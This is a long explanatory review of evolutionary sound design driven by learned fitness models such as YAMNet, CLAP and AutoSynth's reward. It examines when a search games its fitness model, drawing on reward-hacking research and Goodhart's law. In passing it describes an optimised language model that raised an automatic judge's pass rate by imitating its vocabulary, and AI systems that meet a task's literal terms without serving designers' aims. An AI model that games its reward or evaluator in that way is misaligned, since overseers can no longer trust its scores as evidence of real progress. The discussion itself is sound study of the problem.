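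Sounds that scored highly in one class often descended from elites in another. On average, each cell of the main runs had 34.3 successive elites, and 21.7 of them (63 per cent) had a parent from a different cell, compared with 17.9 per cent in the image version of the Innovation Engine. One family line passed back and forth between musical and non-musical classes before it produced the elites for banjo, sitar and Carnatic music. Along the way, when about four fifths of the run was over, it held the "Echo" cell with a confidence of only 0.13. Even elites that score this low may be useful as ancestors.

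The search could satisfy the classifier without variety, though. When Jónsson and colleagues ran ten separate searches, each for a single class such as banjo, choir or aircraft, the average confidence was higher than for the same classes in the main runs. The encodings became so large and slow to render that the researchers stopped these searches at 50,000 iterations, a sixth of the usual length. They had not expected the result and suggest that the small set of classes may explain it.

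The 2026 version adds duration as a second dimension of the grid. Each class has five cells, for sounds of 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10 seconds, for a total of 2,605 cells. The total confidence averaged about 1,409 over five runs, or 0.54 per cell. Splitting the pattern-producing network into several, one for each frequency range, gave about 1,427, a difference well within the variation between runs.

In this experiment, an encoding could produce a sound of any length, but the best one-second violin was seldom a good five-second violin. After 1,000 generations, each duration had more than 300 distinct encodings among its elites, but only around 120 encodings held cells at two durations, and only a handful at three. The overlap shrank further as the runs went on.

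Competition explains part of this, since a slightly better violin sound replaces a good one in its cell. But Jónsson and colleagues also observed that elites from the half-second runs often did not sound convincing for their class at other lengths. The search had found a half-second of audio that YAMNet scored highly, but not an instrument that could hold a note. Each run scored its sounds at a single length, so the fitness function did not reward sounds that also worked at other lengths.

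### Labels and listeners

Jónsson and colleagues listened to the results and found the sounds made with the processing graph more appealing than those made without it. They suggest that people used to classic synthesizers may simply prefer familiar sounds. The listening was informal, and the researchers were judging their own system, presumably knowing which version had made each sound. Their preference is therefore only weak evidence that higher total confidence meant better sound.

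The group is less positive about realism, concluding that many high-scoring sounds are not the most realistic examples of their class, especially outside the musical instruments. It attributes this to the weakness that Nguyen and colleagues had found in image classifiers. In a second 2024 paper, *Cultivating Open-Earedness with Sound Objects discovered by Open-Ended Evolutionary Systems*, Jónsson, Erdem and colleagues make the stronger claim that the sounds are "often not representative" of their class despite high confidence. They also say they have not conducted a structured human evaluation. The mismatch between the classifier's labels and what people hear is therefore well supported as an observation, but nobody has measured how common it is or whether it gets worse as confidence rises.

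The test would not take long, since all 521 final sounds from one main run play in less than four and a half minutes. The group has released 128,563 sound files from its 2024 experiments. Listeners could hear each sound without its label and choose between the intended class and a few others. If they chose correctly for most sounds with a YAMNet confidence of 0.9 and for few with a confidence of 0.3, that confidence would be a useful guide to what people hear. Including earlier elites from the same cells would show whether the later gains in confidence were audible.

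Jónsson and colleagues call the mismatch a trait of their experiments, not a drawback, because they want new sounds more than imitations. A metallic buzz that scores 0.9 as a banjo shows that the search has gamed the classifier if the goal is a convincing banjo, but the same buzz may be a success if the goal is a sound nobody has heard before. In that case the classifier has served its purpose by pushing the search in 521 directions. One listener to a piece composed from the evolved sounds wrote that they had "never quite heard anything like this before".

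However, that defence changes how the confidence score is used. A classifier's confidence is highest for sounds that closely fit a known label, and it does not measure how interesting a sound is. In this use, the 521 classes supply the variety, while the score within each class still favours sounds closest to what YAMNet has learned as typical. The group has since begun to separate these two roles, and its December 2025 study drops the classifier.

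## Text-to-sound matching as a fitness model

YAMNet can only score a sound against its 521 classes, which include "Banjo" but not "a marble rolling down a drainpipe". A text-to-audio matching model scores how well any sound matches any description, so a designer can type a description and evolve sounds towards it. The usual choice is CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining), a family of models that place text and audio in one vector space.

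### How CLAP learns to match text and audio

Microsoft researchers introduced the method in *CLAP* (2022), using 128,000 recordings paired with descriptions. Later that year, *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAION-CLAP, a larger version trained on up to 2.5 million pairs. LAION-CLAP has two neural networks called encoders. One turns a recording into a vector of 512 numbers, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both encoders so that the vectors for a recording and its description point in similar directions.

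The usual measure of this is the cosine similarity of the audio vector a and the text vector t:

similarity(a, t) = (a · t) / (|a| |t|)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line divides by their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Some papers instead report the distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so lower is better.

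During training the model receives a batch of pairs, up to 4,608 at a time. It compares each recording with every description in the batch and converts the similarities into shares with softmax, as a classifier does with its raw scores:

share of the right description = e^(similarity(aᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(similarity(aᵢ, tⱼ)/τ)

Here τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose a batch has three descriptions and τ is 0.1. A recording of rain has a similarity of 0.5 to "rain on a roof", 0.2 to "a dog barking" and 0.1 to "a violin". The right description then gets a share of about 94 per cent. Training raises that share, and it also raises the share that the right recording gets when each description is compared with all the recordings.

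This procedure only requires the right description to have a higher similarity than the others in the batch. It does not reward higher similarity for better or more typical recordings of rain. A search that uses similarity alone as fitness also leaves out the comparison with other descriptions. If an evolved sound has a similarity of 0.60 to "rain" and 0.65 to "bacon frying", its fitness in a search for rain is still 0.60.

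The descriptions are noisy too. About four fifths of the 633,526 pairs the group collected came from Freesound, a website where people upload recordings, and some smaller sources supplied only file names as text. The group added 1.9 million clips from AudioSet, a collection of labelled YouTube excerpts, and used a language model to expand keywords into sentences. The model turned keywords about a washing-machine door into a sentence in which a person closes their eyes and "thuds the lid".

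LAION-CLAP works well on real recordings. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested three versions on ESC-50, a collection of environmental recordings in 50 classes. Each version labelled a recording with the class name that had the highest similarity to it, and the versions got between 88 and 91 per cent right.

### How closely the score follows listeners

Picking the right label for a sound out of 50 is easier than grading how well the sound fits one description, but evolution depends on the grading. Late in a run, all the candidates may sound roughly like rain, and the fitness model has to identify the closest match.

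*Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) compared similarity scores with listeners' ratings of 2,405 text-audio pairs, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 10 (exact match). The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.280 for LAION-CLAP and 0.278 for a Microsoft CLAP model.

Some of the disagreement must come from the ratings, since only about four listeners rated each pair. But when Takano and colleagues trained LAION-CLAP further on 1,925 rated pairs, the correlation on the same test rose to 0.457, so the ratings were more predictable than the original model's scores suggested. For pairs that listeners had rated above 5, the original model's correlation was 0.162. A narrower range of ratings tends to lower any correlation, but a search that is going well has to rank candidates within such a range.

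People often describe the timbre of synthesizer sounds with words such as "warm" or "bright". *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?* (2025) compared four matching models and found that all of them matched human perception of timbre only to a limited extent, with LAION-CLAP the closest. The models captured changes from reverberation more reliably than changes from an equaliser, which alters the balance of frequencies much as a synthesizer's filter does.

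*Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (Martel, 2026) cites mixed findings. Earlier work found that CLAP captures timbre well, but another group argued that it fails to quantify noise or reverberation. If that group is right about noise, a search on a CLAP score would put little selection pressure on removing hiss from a sound.

### CTAG's algorithm

CTAG is the system that Cherep and colleagues built around the 78-setting synthesizer described earlier. It needs no training of its own, because LAION-CLAP already exists and the search starts afresh for each prompt. In the official configuration, a run goes as follows:

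1. The text encoder turns the prompt, for example "bees buzzing", into a vector. This happens only once.
2. The program draws 50 lists of 78 synthesizer settings, with each setting at random between 0 and 1.
3. The synthesizer renders each list as a two-second sound.
4. The audio encoder turns each sound into a vector, and the similarity of that vector to the prompt's vector is the sound's fitness.
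5. An evolution strategy uses the scores to propose 50 new lists, and the program goes back to step 3.

After 300 rounds, the program returns the settings with the highest similarity. By then it has scored 15,000 sounds, which takes about 50 seconds on a single graphics processor.

An evolution strategy keeps a central value and a spread for each setting, draws new candidates around the centre, and moves the centre towards the candidates that scored well. It doesn't cross pairs of parents as GenJam does. CTAG uses the Learned Evolution Strategy (LES), in which a small neural network sets how strongly each candidate moves the centre. The designers of LES had already trained that network on other optimisation problems.

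Cherep and colleagues first tried to improve the settings by following the gradient, which means calculating which small change to each setting would raise the score, but their synthesizer's gradients were too unstable. They then compared several search algorithms that need only the scores, including random search and a simple genetic algorithm. LES reached the highest similarity within 300 rounds, and a separate classifier also recognised its sounds most often. This is modest evidence that raising the CLAP score made the sounds more recognisable, at least across these algorithms.

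Two-second sounds did better than sounds of one, three or four seconds. LAION-CLAP expects ten seconds of audio, and Wu, Chen and colleagues describe repeating shorter clips to fill that time. If CTAG's copy of the model does the same, it scores five repetitions of each two-second sound, which may favour prompts for repetitive sounds, such as "machine gun".

### Evolved sounds that outscore real ones

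Cherep and colleagues generated sounds for the 50 class names of ESC-50 and for 50 classes from AudioSet. They compared CTAG with AudioGen and AudioLDM, two neural networks that generate audio directly from text. The table gives the average LAION-CLAP similarity, the share of sounds that a separate classifier labelled correctly, and the share that people identified correctly in a listening test.

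| Sounds | CLAP, ESC-50 | Classifier, ESC-50 | CLAP, AudioSet | Classifier, AudioSet | Listeners, ten AudioSet prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTAG | 0.585 | 16.4% | 0.573 | 26.2% | 56.0% |
| AudioGen | 0.277 | 54.0% | 0.249 | 51.6% | 59.5% |
| AudioLDM | 0.173 | 23.0% | 0.166 | 17.4% | 34.0% |
| Real recordings | 0.416 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not in the test |

On the ESC-50 prompts, CTAG came first by a wide margin on CLAP score, which it had optimised, and last on the classifier test. Its sounds also had higher CLAP scores than real recordings of the things named in the prompts. Cherep and colleagues say that CTAG "trivially achieves" the higher score because its search maximises that score, and they conclude that other measures are needed. The search chose each CTAG sound from thousands for its CLAP score, but nobody had selected the real recordings that way.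 A real recording of a dog also includes background sounds and the effects of the room and microphone, which the word "dog" doesn't describe.

AudioGen's low similarity may also have a technical cause. CTAG renders audio at 48,000 samples per second, the rate LAION-CLAP was trained on, while neural generators often work at 16,000, so they cannot produce the highest frequencies. By one measure, CTAG's ESC-50 sounds had 11 times as much high-frequency content as AudioGen's. If LAION-CLAP gives lower scores to sounds with less high-frequency content, part of CTAG's lead over AudioGen comes from this difference rather than from a better match to the prompts.

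The classifier's accuracy on CTAG's sounds was 16.4 per cent, well above the 2 per cent expected from guessing among 50 classes but far below the 54.0 per cent for AudioGen's. Putting the class names into the phrase "Sound of a ..." lowered CTAG's accuracy to 11.4 per cent and raised AudioGen's to 69.0.

These figures don't necessarily mean that CTAG failed. Cherep and colleagues wanted sounds that, like sketches, convey the idea of a thing without imitating a recording of it, but they had adapted the ESC-50 classifier to real recordings. As with the Oslo system's banjos, whether the high score counts as gaming depends on what the designer wanted.

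The listening test is more favourable to CTAG. Ten people, recruited online, each listened to 60 sounds, 20 from each system, and chose a label for each sound from a list of ten. They identified 56.0 per cent of CTAG's sounds and 59.5 per cent of AudioGen's. The difference is not significant, but a test with only ten listeners could not have detected a modest one. Listeners were less confident about CTAG's sounds than about AudioGen's (2.99 against 3.48 on a five-point scale) and rated CTAG's as more like artistic interpretations (3.54 against 2.32).

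The listeners' 56.0 per cent and the classifier's 16.4 per cent come from different prompts, so the gap between them doesn't show that people recognise sounds the classifier misses. The classifier's 26.2 per cent on the 50 AudioSet prompts is a fairer comparison, because the ten listening prompts were a subset of those 50. But the classifier chose among 50 labels and the listeners among ten. The researchers had also picked the ten to cover a wide range of meanings, which probably made them easier to tell apart.

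With the AudioSet prompts, listeners recognised nearly as many sounds from CTAG as from AudioGen, but the classifier recognised about half as many. This suggests that the classifier underrates abstract sounds. The comparison doesn't show that the last rounds of the search were worth running, because the listeners judged only finished sounds.

Jo and Choi (2026) later raised the score further in *CTAG-FX*. They ran CTAG on ten prompts, and the average similarity rose from 0.145 to 0.617 over 300 rounds. They also built a version that starts half its candidates from stored settings, chosen from 67 good results of earlier CTAG runs. Its average similarity rose from 0.298 to 0.755.

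Both versions gained about the same amount during the search, so Jo and Choi attribute the difference to the better starting points. Their version also has a language model rewrite the prompt into wording better suited to CLAP, and the score apparently measures how well the sound matches the rewritten text. Some of the gain may therefore come from a description that is easier to match rather than a better sound. Jo and Choi plan a listening test and say that similarity scores do not show that people hear a match.

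A CLAP score by itself also appears to let flaws through. *FxSearcher* (Ki, Kim and colleagues, 2025) searches for audio-effect settings that make a recording fit a description, and it adds a guiding prompt to the score to prevent unwanted artifacts.

### AutoSynth's eight-part reward

*AutoSynth* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, October 2026) compared CTAG with newer systems, using a matching model that none of the systems had optimised against. The paper's own system, also called AutoSynth, is a neural network that converts a sound into a program for the free synthesizer Helm. Each program has up to four notes, 133 settings and up to 13 modulation routes (connections through which one part of the synthesizer varies another). To work from text, AutoSynth uses the audio generator Stable Audio 3 to produce a sound from the description, then converts that sound into a program.

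The network first trained on two million pairs of sounds and programs, made by varying Helm's 274 factory presets. It then proposed eight programs for each target sound, Helm rendered them, and a reward function scored the results. Training made programs that scored above their group's average more likely. This is reinforcement learning rather than evolution because it changes the network's weights instead of a population of sounds. But it also selects on a proxy score, so it can go wrong in the same way as evolution with a learned fitness model.

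The reward is a weighted sum of eight parts. Distances count against a sound, and similarities and ratings count in its favour.

| Part of the reward | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Pitch distance | difference in the internal features of a network that transcribes notes | 12 |
| CLAP distance | difference from the target sound and, where there is one, its description | 8 |
| Spectral optimal transport (SOT) | how far energy would have to move along the frequency scale to match the target | 3.58 |
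| Content Enjoyment (CE) | predicted rating of how enjoyable the sound is | 1 |
| Content Usefulness (CU) | predicted rating of how useful the sound is as material | 1 |
| Loudness envelope | similarity in how loudness changes over time | 0.24 |
| Multi-scale spectral distance (MSS) | difference between spectrograms at three time scales | 0.11 |
| Warped MFCC distance | difference in coarse spectral shape after aligning the timing | 0.07 |

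The weights are a poor guide to importance because the parts of the reward have very different ranges. For example, with recordings from the FSD50K collection as targets, the second stage of training reduced the average MSS from 24.33 to 13.00, which raised the reward by about 1.25 points at a weight of 0.11. The CLAP distance between the sounds and the recordings fell from 0.73 to 0.67, which raised the reward by only 0.48 points despite the much larger weight.

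Wu, Chin and colleagues kept two measures out of the reward. The first is LanguageBind, another model that matches text with audio. In *LanguageBind*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2023) froze an existing text encoder and trained encoders for audio, video and other data to match its output. The audio encoder started as an image model and processes spectrograms as pictures, so its design is quite different from CLAP's. But the two models may share some errors, because their contrastive training is similar and some of LanguageBind's audio came from Freesound, which also supplied most of the recordings collected for LAION-CLAP.

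The other held-out measure, Production Quality (PQ), is less independent of AutoSynth's reward. *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics* (2025) defines PQ as a rating of a sound's technical quality, not its appeal. The same model predicts PQ and three other ratings, including CE and CU, which are in the reward. Training that exploits an error in the enjoyment rating (CE) could therefore raise PQ as well.

### The comparison with CTAG

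The text-to-sound test used 128 short sound-design prompts written by Google's Gemini and 256 descriptions that came with real recordings in FSD50K. Those recordings include speech and environmental sounds that a synthesizer can hardly produce. The table shows the average distance between text and sound, so lower is better. The first four systems produce synthesizer settings. Stable Audio 3 and Woosh generate audio directly and serve as reference points.

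| System | CLAP, Gemini | LanguageBind, Gemini | CLAP, FSD50K | LanguageBind, FSD50K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTAG | 0.519 | 0.645 | 0.66 | 0.723 |
| AutoSynth | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.77 | 0.793 |
| DDSynth-RL | 0.607 | 0.678 | 0.80 | 0.809 |
| Synth Permutations | 0.642 | 0.718 | 0.78 | 0.787 |
| Stable Audio 3 | 0.546 | 0.614 | 0.50 | 0.573 |
| Woosh | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.48 | 0.591 |

On the Gemini prompts, CTAG had the best CLAP distance of the six systems but only the fourth-best LanguageBind distance, behind Stable Audio 3 (0.614), Woosh and AutoSynth. Wu, Chin and colleagues conclude that CLAP scores alone are not enough to establish how well CTAG's sounds match the text. That seems right, although CTAG trails AutoSynth on LanguageBind by only 0.007, and they report no margin of error for that difference.

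CTAG's CLAP result in the AutoSynth tests is more impressive than it looks, because CTAG had the best score on a model that AutoSynth's reward uses and CTAG's search did not. CTAG's search maximised LAION-CLAP, and the 0.585 in the original study is a LAION-CLAP score. The AutoSynth tests use Microsoft's 2023 model, which Elizalde, Deshmukh and Wang (2023) trained on 4.6 million pairs with a different text encoder in *Natural Language Supervision for General-Purpose Audio Representations*.

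CTAG's gains on LAION-CLAP thus carried over at least partly to a second model. Its sounds may really fit the descriptions, or the two models may make similar mistakes, as the image classifiers did when pictures evolved on one of them also fooled another. Both audio models were trained on AudioSet and FSD50K, and their audio encoders share a basic design.

CTAG's lead over other generators is largest on LAION-CLAP, which is weak evidence of some overfitting to that model. In the original study, CTAG scored 0.308 higher than AudioGen on LAION-CLAP. Against Stable Audio 3, it scored 0.027 higher on the Microsoft model and 0.031 lower on LanguageBind. The evidence is weak because Stable Audio 3 is much newer than AudioGen and the prompts were different. Scoring one set of CTAG sounds with all three models would show how much of the gain carries over.

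On the FSD50K prompts, by contrast, CTAG clearly led the four synthesizer systems on both CLAP, which it optimised, and LanguageBind, which was held out. Stable Audio 3 and Woosh scored far higher on both. One possible reason for CTAG's lead is that the other three systems first had to imitate an audio clip that their synthesizers could not reproduce, while CTAG could search for any sound that suited the text.

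Ten sound professionals also rated the results from 1 to 5, without knowing which system made each sound. On the Gemini prompts, AutoSynth scored highest among the synthesizer systems for both faithfulness to the text and quality as material. On FSD50K it tied with CTAG for faithfulness, although CTAG's LanguageBind score was much higher. Wu, Chin and colleagues suggest that poorer sound quality may have lowered the faithfulness ratings. Each average is based on only 50 ratings. The systems also use different synthesizers, so a low rating may reflect the synthesizer more than the search.

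The held-out measures also show where AutoSynth's own reward stopped helping. On the Gemini prompts, the second stage of training improved every reported score, including the LanguageBind distance, which fell from 0.671 to 0.638. On the FSD50K prompts, the enjoyment, usefulness and quality ratings all rose, but the LanguageBind distance grew from 0.776 to 0.793, and the CLAP distance to the text barely moved, from 0.768 to 0.771. The sounds also became less similar to the matching real recordings, as measured by a sound-event classifier. These changes are small, but they suggest that training shifted towards sounds that the rating model scores higher and that fit the description slightly less well.

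## What counts as gaming a fitness model

Whether AutoSynth's shift towards higher-rated sounds was gaming or a reasonable trade-off depends on what the designer wanted and on why the score rose. A search games a fitness model when

- the proxy score rises,
- the target does not rise with it, and
- the score rises because of features that the model rewards for reasons unrelated to the target.

In reinforcement learning, researchers call a similar failure reward hacking. Some of their definitions are stricter than this one and some are looser.

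### Why all three conditions matter

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) has one of the loosest definitions, requiring only that the proxy greatly exceed the true reward in at least one possible case. By that standard, almost any fitness model is hacked before the search begins, since it surely overrates at least one of the billions of sounds a synthesizer can make. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They proved that, over the full range of randomised strategies, this holds only if the proxy or the true reward rates everything the same. Nearly every fitness model therefore has a flaw that a search could exploit, and the flaw alone doesn't mean that the model has been gamed.

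A large error can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. If a model rates every melody 10 points too high, it still ranks them correctly, and a tournament picks the same parents. In a program that copies melodies in proportion to fitness, the error only weakens selection. Melodies worth 10 and 20 points would get copies in the ratio 2 to 3 instead of 1 to 2.

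Definitions of gaming differ most over what has to happen to the target. Suppose a search for flute sounds gives the following invented results, where listeners rate the best sound so far from 0 to 10.

| Generations | Proxy score | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | rises from 0.40 to 0.60 | rises from 4.0 to 6.5 |
| 50 to 100 | rises from 0.60 to 0.75 | stays at 6.5 |
| 100 to 200 | rises from 0.75 to 0.90 | falls from 6.5 to 5.0 |

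Under the definition used here, gaming may begin at generation 50. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) requires true quality to fall, so under its definition gaming would start at generation 100. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires the result to be worse than a baseline, such as ordinary behaviour before optimisation. If the baseline is the starting population, this run would not count as reward hacking, because the final rating of 5.0 is still an improvement.

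Laidlaw and colleagues used a baseline as the threshold for hacking because a mediocre result hardly seems "hacked". This works well in their traffic simulation, where average speed was the proxy for short commutes. The optimised cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing but left other drivers stuck, and the total commute became far worse than with ordinary human driving. In sound design, a baseline of random patches is too lenient, because they are usually so poor that almost anything beats them.

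A search can also game a fitness model without making its results worse. Wahi describes a change to a language model's instructions that raised its pass rate with an automatic judge from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The model had picked up the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision in finding defects was unchanged. Such gaming wastes effort and gives a false impression of progress. However, these cases are hard to establish, because a small listening test can't distinguish no improvement from a slight one.

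If the score rises but listeners hear no improvement, whether the search has gamed the model depends on why the score rose. Between generations 50 and 100, the mutations might have removed hiss that was already too faint to hear. That would not be gaming, because removing hiss does improve a flute sound when the hiss is audible. The search would have gamed the model if the mutations had instead added a click that happened to accompany the flutes in the training recordings.

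The search can game a fitness model without intending anything, so words such as "gaming" and "exploiting" are metaphors here. Wahi notes that an optimiser can exploit a model's weakness without representing it, just by keeping the high-scoring outputs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including systems that met the literal terms of a task without doing what their designers wanted.

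### A classifier that relied on tempo

A researcher has to change one feature at a time to find out why a score rises. *The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) did this with a neural network that sorted ballroom dance music into seven styles, such as tango and waltz. The network labelled 190 of 206 test recordings correctly. Sturm calls a system a "horse" if it appears to solve a problem but doesn't, after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from the people questioning him.

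The creators of the music collection wanted systems to learn the characteristic rhythms of each style. But the styles also differ in tempo, and a simple program that received only each recording's tempo, halved or doubled for some styles, did about as well as the network. Shifting the pitch of the recordings by up to 16 per cent had little effect on the network. But Sturm could lower its accuracy to the level of guessing, or raise it to a perfect score, by changing the recordings' speed by at most 6 per cent. The network also gave confident style labels to plain, repeated bursts of noise when they came at certain rates. Stressing every third burst, as in a waltz, did not make it favour "waltz".

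Sturm then used the network much as a composer would use a fitness model. He generated 6,020 random rhythms, played them on typical jive instruments at jive tempos, and kept the 447 that the network labelled with maximum confidence. The network labelled only 128 of these as jive. It labelled 122 as waltz, although every rhythm had four beats to the measure and a waltz has three. Sturm could hardly hear any resemblance between the rhythms he kept and the styles the network had assigned to them. In an earlier experiment with two other classifiers, listeners could not identify the genres of excerpts that the classifiers had labelled with high confidence.

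This was a random search with no breeding, so even weak optimisation can expose an irrelevant cue. Romero, Machado and Santos Ares had proposed a similar test for automatic critics in *Artificial Music Critics*. In their test, evolution maximises the critic's score to see whether it finds "abnormal pieces" that score highly despite their poor quality.

One objection is that tempo is relevant to ballroom dancing, which has official tempo limits for competitions. Sturm replies that researchers usually treat rhythm and tempo separately, that the limits govern competitions and not musical styles, and that several recordings in the collection fall outside them. He adds that the original task was to recognise rhythms, so accepting tempo afterwards changes the task, and that the network would not help a composer who needs a typical tango rhythm. The last two replies matter most for evolution, because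 tempo is a relevant cue if the target is music at a speed that suits tango dancers, but not if the target is a tango rhythm.

Accuracy on held-back recordings would not reveal the problem, because the same tempos go with the same styles there too. Choosing a fitness model by accuracy can even lead a designer to the wrong one. Sturm imagines a system that really recognises waltz rhythms but guesses among the other styles. Its accuracy would be about 28.5 per cent, so the designer would discard it for the model that relies on tempo.

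Newer models that score musical quality have similar weaknesses. *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* (2026) examines SongEval, a widely used model trained on people's ratings of generated songs. The ratings differed systematically between genres, and the model's scores came to depend strongly on features related to genre. A search could therefore raise a song's score by changing its genre without improving the song. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) reports that its own model tends to score classical, jazz and pop above electronic and experimental music, though the bias was weaker when the model compared pairs of clips. Genre bias would matter little in a search that stays within one genre.

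### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind these failures is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), only some of which produce gaming.

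The regressional variant needs nothing more than an inexact measure. In the simplest case,

M = G + noise

where M is the measured score and G is the true quality. A candidate with a very high M probably has a high G but also some lucky noise. If quality and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a melody that scores 20 points above average is on average only 10 points better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable. But a higher score still goes with higher quality on average, so selection raises the target, only by less than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The team would probably be disappointing for its height, but nobody has gamed the tape measure. The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that including this variant makes Goodhart's law very broad,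 which is a good reason to keep it out of the definition of gaming.

In the extremal variant, selection pushes candidates out of the range in which the score was a good guide. One cause is a model that is too simple. For example, between two and eight notes per measure, more notes may make a melody livelier, but a model that learns "more is better" from that range will give its highest score to a measure with forty. The other cause is a change in the relationship between the score and what it is meant to measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The unrecognisable images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved are also extremal, since they lay far from every photograph in the training data.

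The causal variant explains how an irrelevant cue can look relevant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates it with written answers. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a model can learn to reward length, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. Similarly, in Sturm's collection, each dance style has its own tempo and rhythm, but speeding up a recording changes only the tempo. Every mutation in an evolutionary search is this kind of intervention, because it can change a cue without changing what used to accompany it.

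The adversarial variant requires another agent with its own goals, and an evolutionary algorithm has no goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection elsewhere, in a footnote, as a form of selection pressure. A musician who adds an inaudible signal to a track so that a streaming service's model will recommend it would be an adversary in their sense.

That musician's track is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to mislead a model. Sturm and Flexer (2023), in *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research*, note that slight, irrelevant changes to a recording can make a successful music system useless, and that such attacks can reveal what the system relies on. Evolution may not be able to exploit the same weaknesses. An attacker can adjust every sample of a recording, while a search that controls three synthesizer settings may be unable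 to produce the required pattern. A successful attack is therefore evidence that the model has a weakness, but not that a particular search has found it.

### Failures that resemble gaming

Poor results under a fitness model often have causes other than gaming. The model may have learned nothing useful, as GenJam's network apparently had. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a proxy to correlate with the true reward over ordinary behaviour. They point out that maximising the exact opposite of the true reward would also make things worse, but this would not be called hacking a good proxy.

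In other cases, the model may be right but the target badly chosen. If a designer asks for a catchy jingle and gets one that listeners can't get out of their heads, the search has succeeded, even if the designer soon hates it. Choosing between similar targets can matter too. In the human labels behind *CMI-RewardBench*, the clip judged more musical was also judged the better fit to the instructions in about 82 per cent of votes, so a system that met one target would fail the other in the remaining votes.

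Gaming is harder to distinguish from a limitation of the synthesizer. If the synthesizer cannot make the desired sound, the best sound the search can find may be poor even under a perfect model. One way to check is to have an expert program the same synthesizer by hand. If listeners prefer the expert's patch but the model scores it lower than the evolved one, the problem is in the model. If the expert can do no better, the synthesizer is probably the limit. Both problems can occur together, since a search that cannot produce a real violin sound may still raise the score with other features the model associates with violins.

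Loss of variety is a separate problem, because selection makes candidates more alike even when every score is accurate. This does no harm if the designer wants one good bass sound, but a designer who wants fifty different ones also needs variety, which a score that rates each sound alone doesn't measure. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), which trains a model to accompany melodies with chords, therefore measures diversity separately from how often the melody's notes belong to the chord. Loss of variety counts as gaming only when the designer wants variety and the sameness itself helps raise the score, for instance because one safe chord scores well under many melodies.

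### Four hard cases

Listeners recognised more than half of CTAG's sounds, which also scored higher on CLAP than real recordings. The search was meant to produce recognisable sketches, so it succeeded overall, and outscoring the recordings is not by itself a sign of gaming. Cherep and colleagues observe that the sounds often exaggerate aspects of the prompt, which can help recognition, just as a caricature can be easier to recognise than a photograph. But the last gains in the score could still have come from features that raise it without helping listeners recognise the sound.

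When a classifier trained on recordings rejects an abstract sound, the rejection counts against the sound only if the target is realism. Cherep and colleagues recall how the composer Suzanne Ciani made Coca-Cola's "pop and pour" effect in the late 1970s with a Buchla synthesizer instead of recording a bottle. If a classifier failed to recognise the effect, the likely reason would be that the classifier had learned only from realistic sounds. Romero and colleagues similarly caution that a critic's failure on an atypical work does not necessarily mean the critic is flawed.

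This also limits what we can learn about gaming from other models. In *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026), training a music generator on any one of three automatic evaluators improved that evaluator's score but lowered at least one of the other two. The paper reasonably calls this consistent with reward hacking. But all three evaluators are stand-ins for human listeners, so a drop in one score doesn't prove that the music got worse, though it is a reason to ask listeners.

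A third difficult case is a noisy sound that scores well on a quality measure. After dropping the classifier, Jónsson and colleagues tried several quality measures, including one that looks for audio faults without comparing the sound to a reference. Suppose this kind of measure gives a harsh roar a high score because it doesn't check for that type of noise. If the designer wanted a clean tone, the search has gamed the measure. But Lerch, Arthur and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music*, point out that a musician may want a distorted synthesizer sound, so it is often impossible to tell an accidental fault from an artistic choice without a reference. If the designer wanted an aggressive lead sound, the roar may be a success, although the measure doesn't take the designer's aim into account.

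Finally, a piece may score well by using a cliché that listeners enjoy. This is clearly gaming if the target is originality, but not if the target is enjoyment, because enjoyment rose. It still isn't gaming enjoyment if the model learned to reward the cliché for a bad reason, such as its frequent use in expensively produced songs. But the model was then right by luck, and its scores may stop matching enjoyment as the search adds more of the cliché.

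### Whether music has a target at all

One could object that the idea of gaming doesn't apply to art, because a melody can't fail regardless of what people think of it, as a bridge does when it collapses. Lerch and colleagues note that a generated piece usually has no unique correct version to compare it with, and Romero and colleagues say that an artwork's value depends on its cultural context and changes over time. If quality is only someone's approval, a model's score may seem to be one more opinion, and people's dislike of a high-scoring melody may seem to be just a difference in taste.

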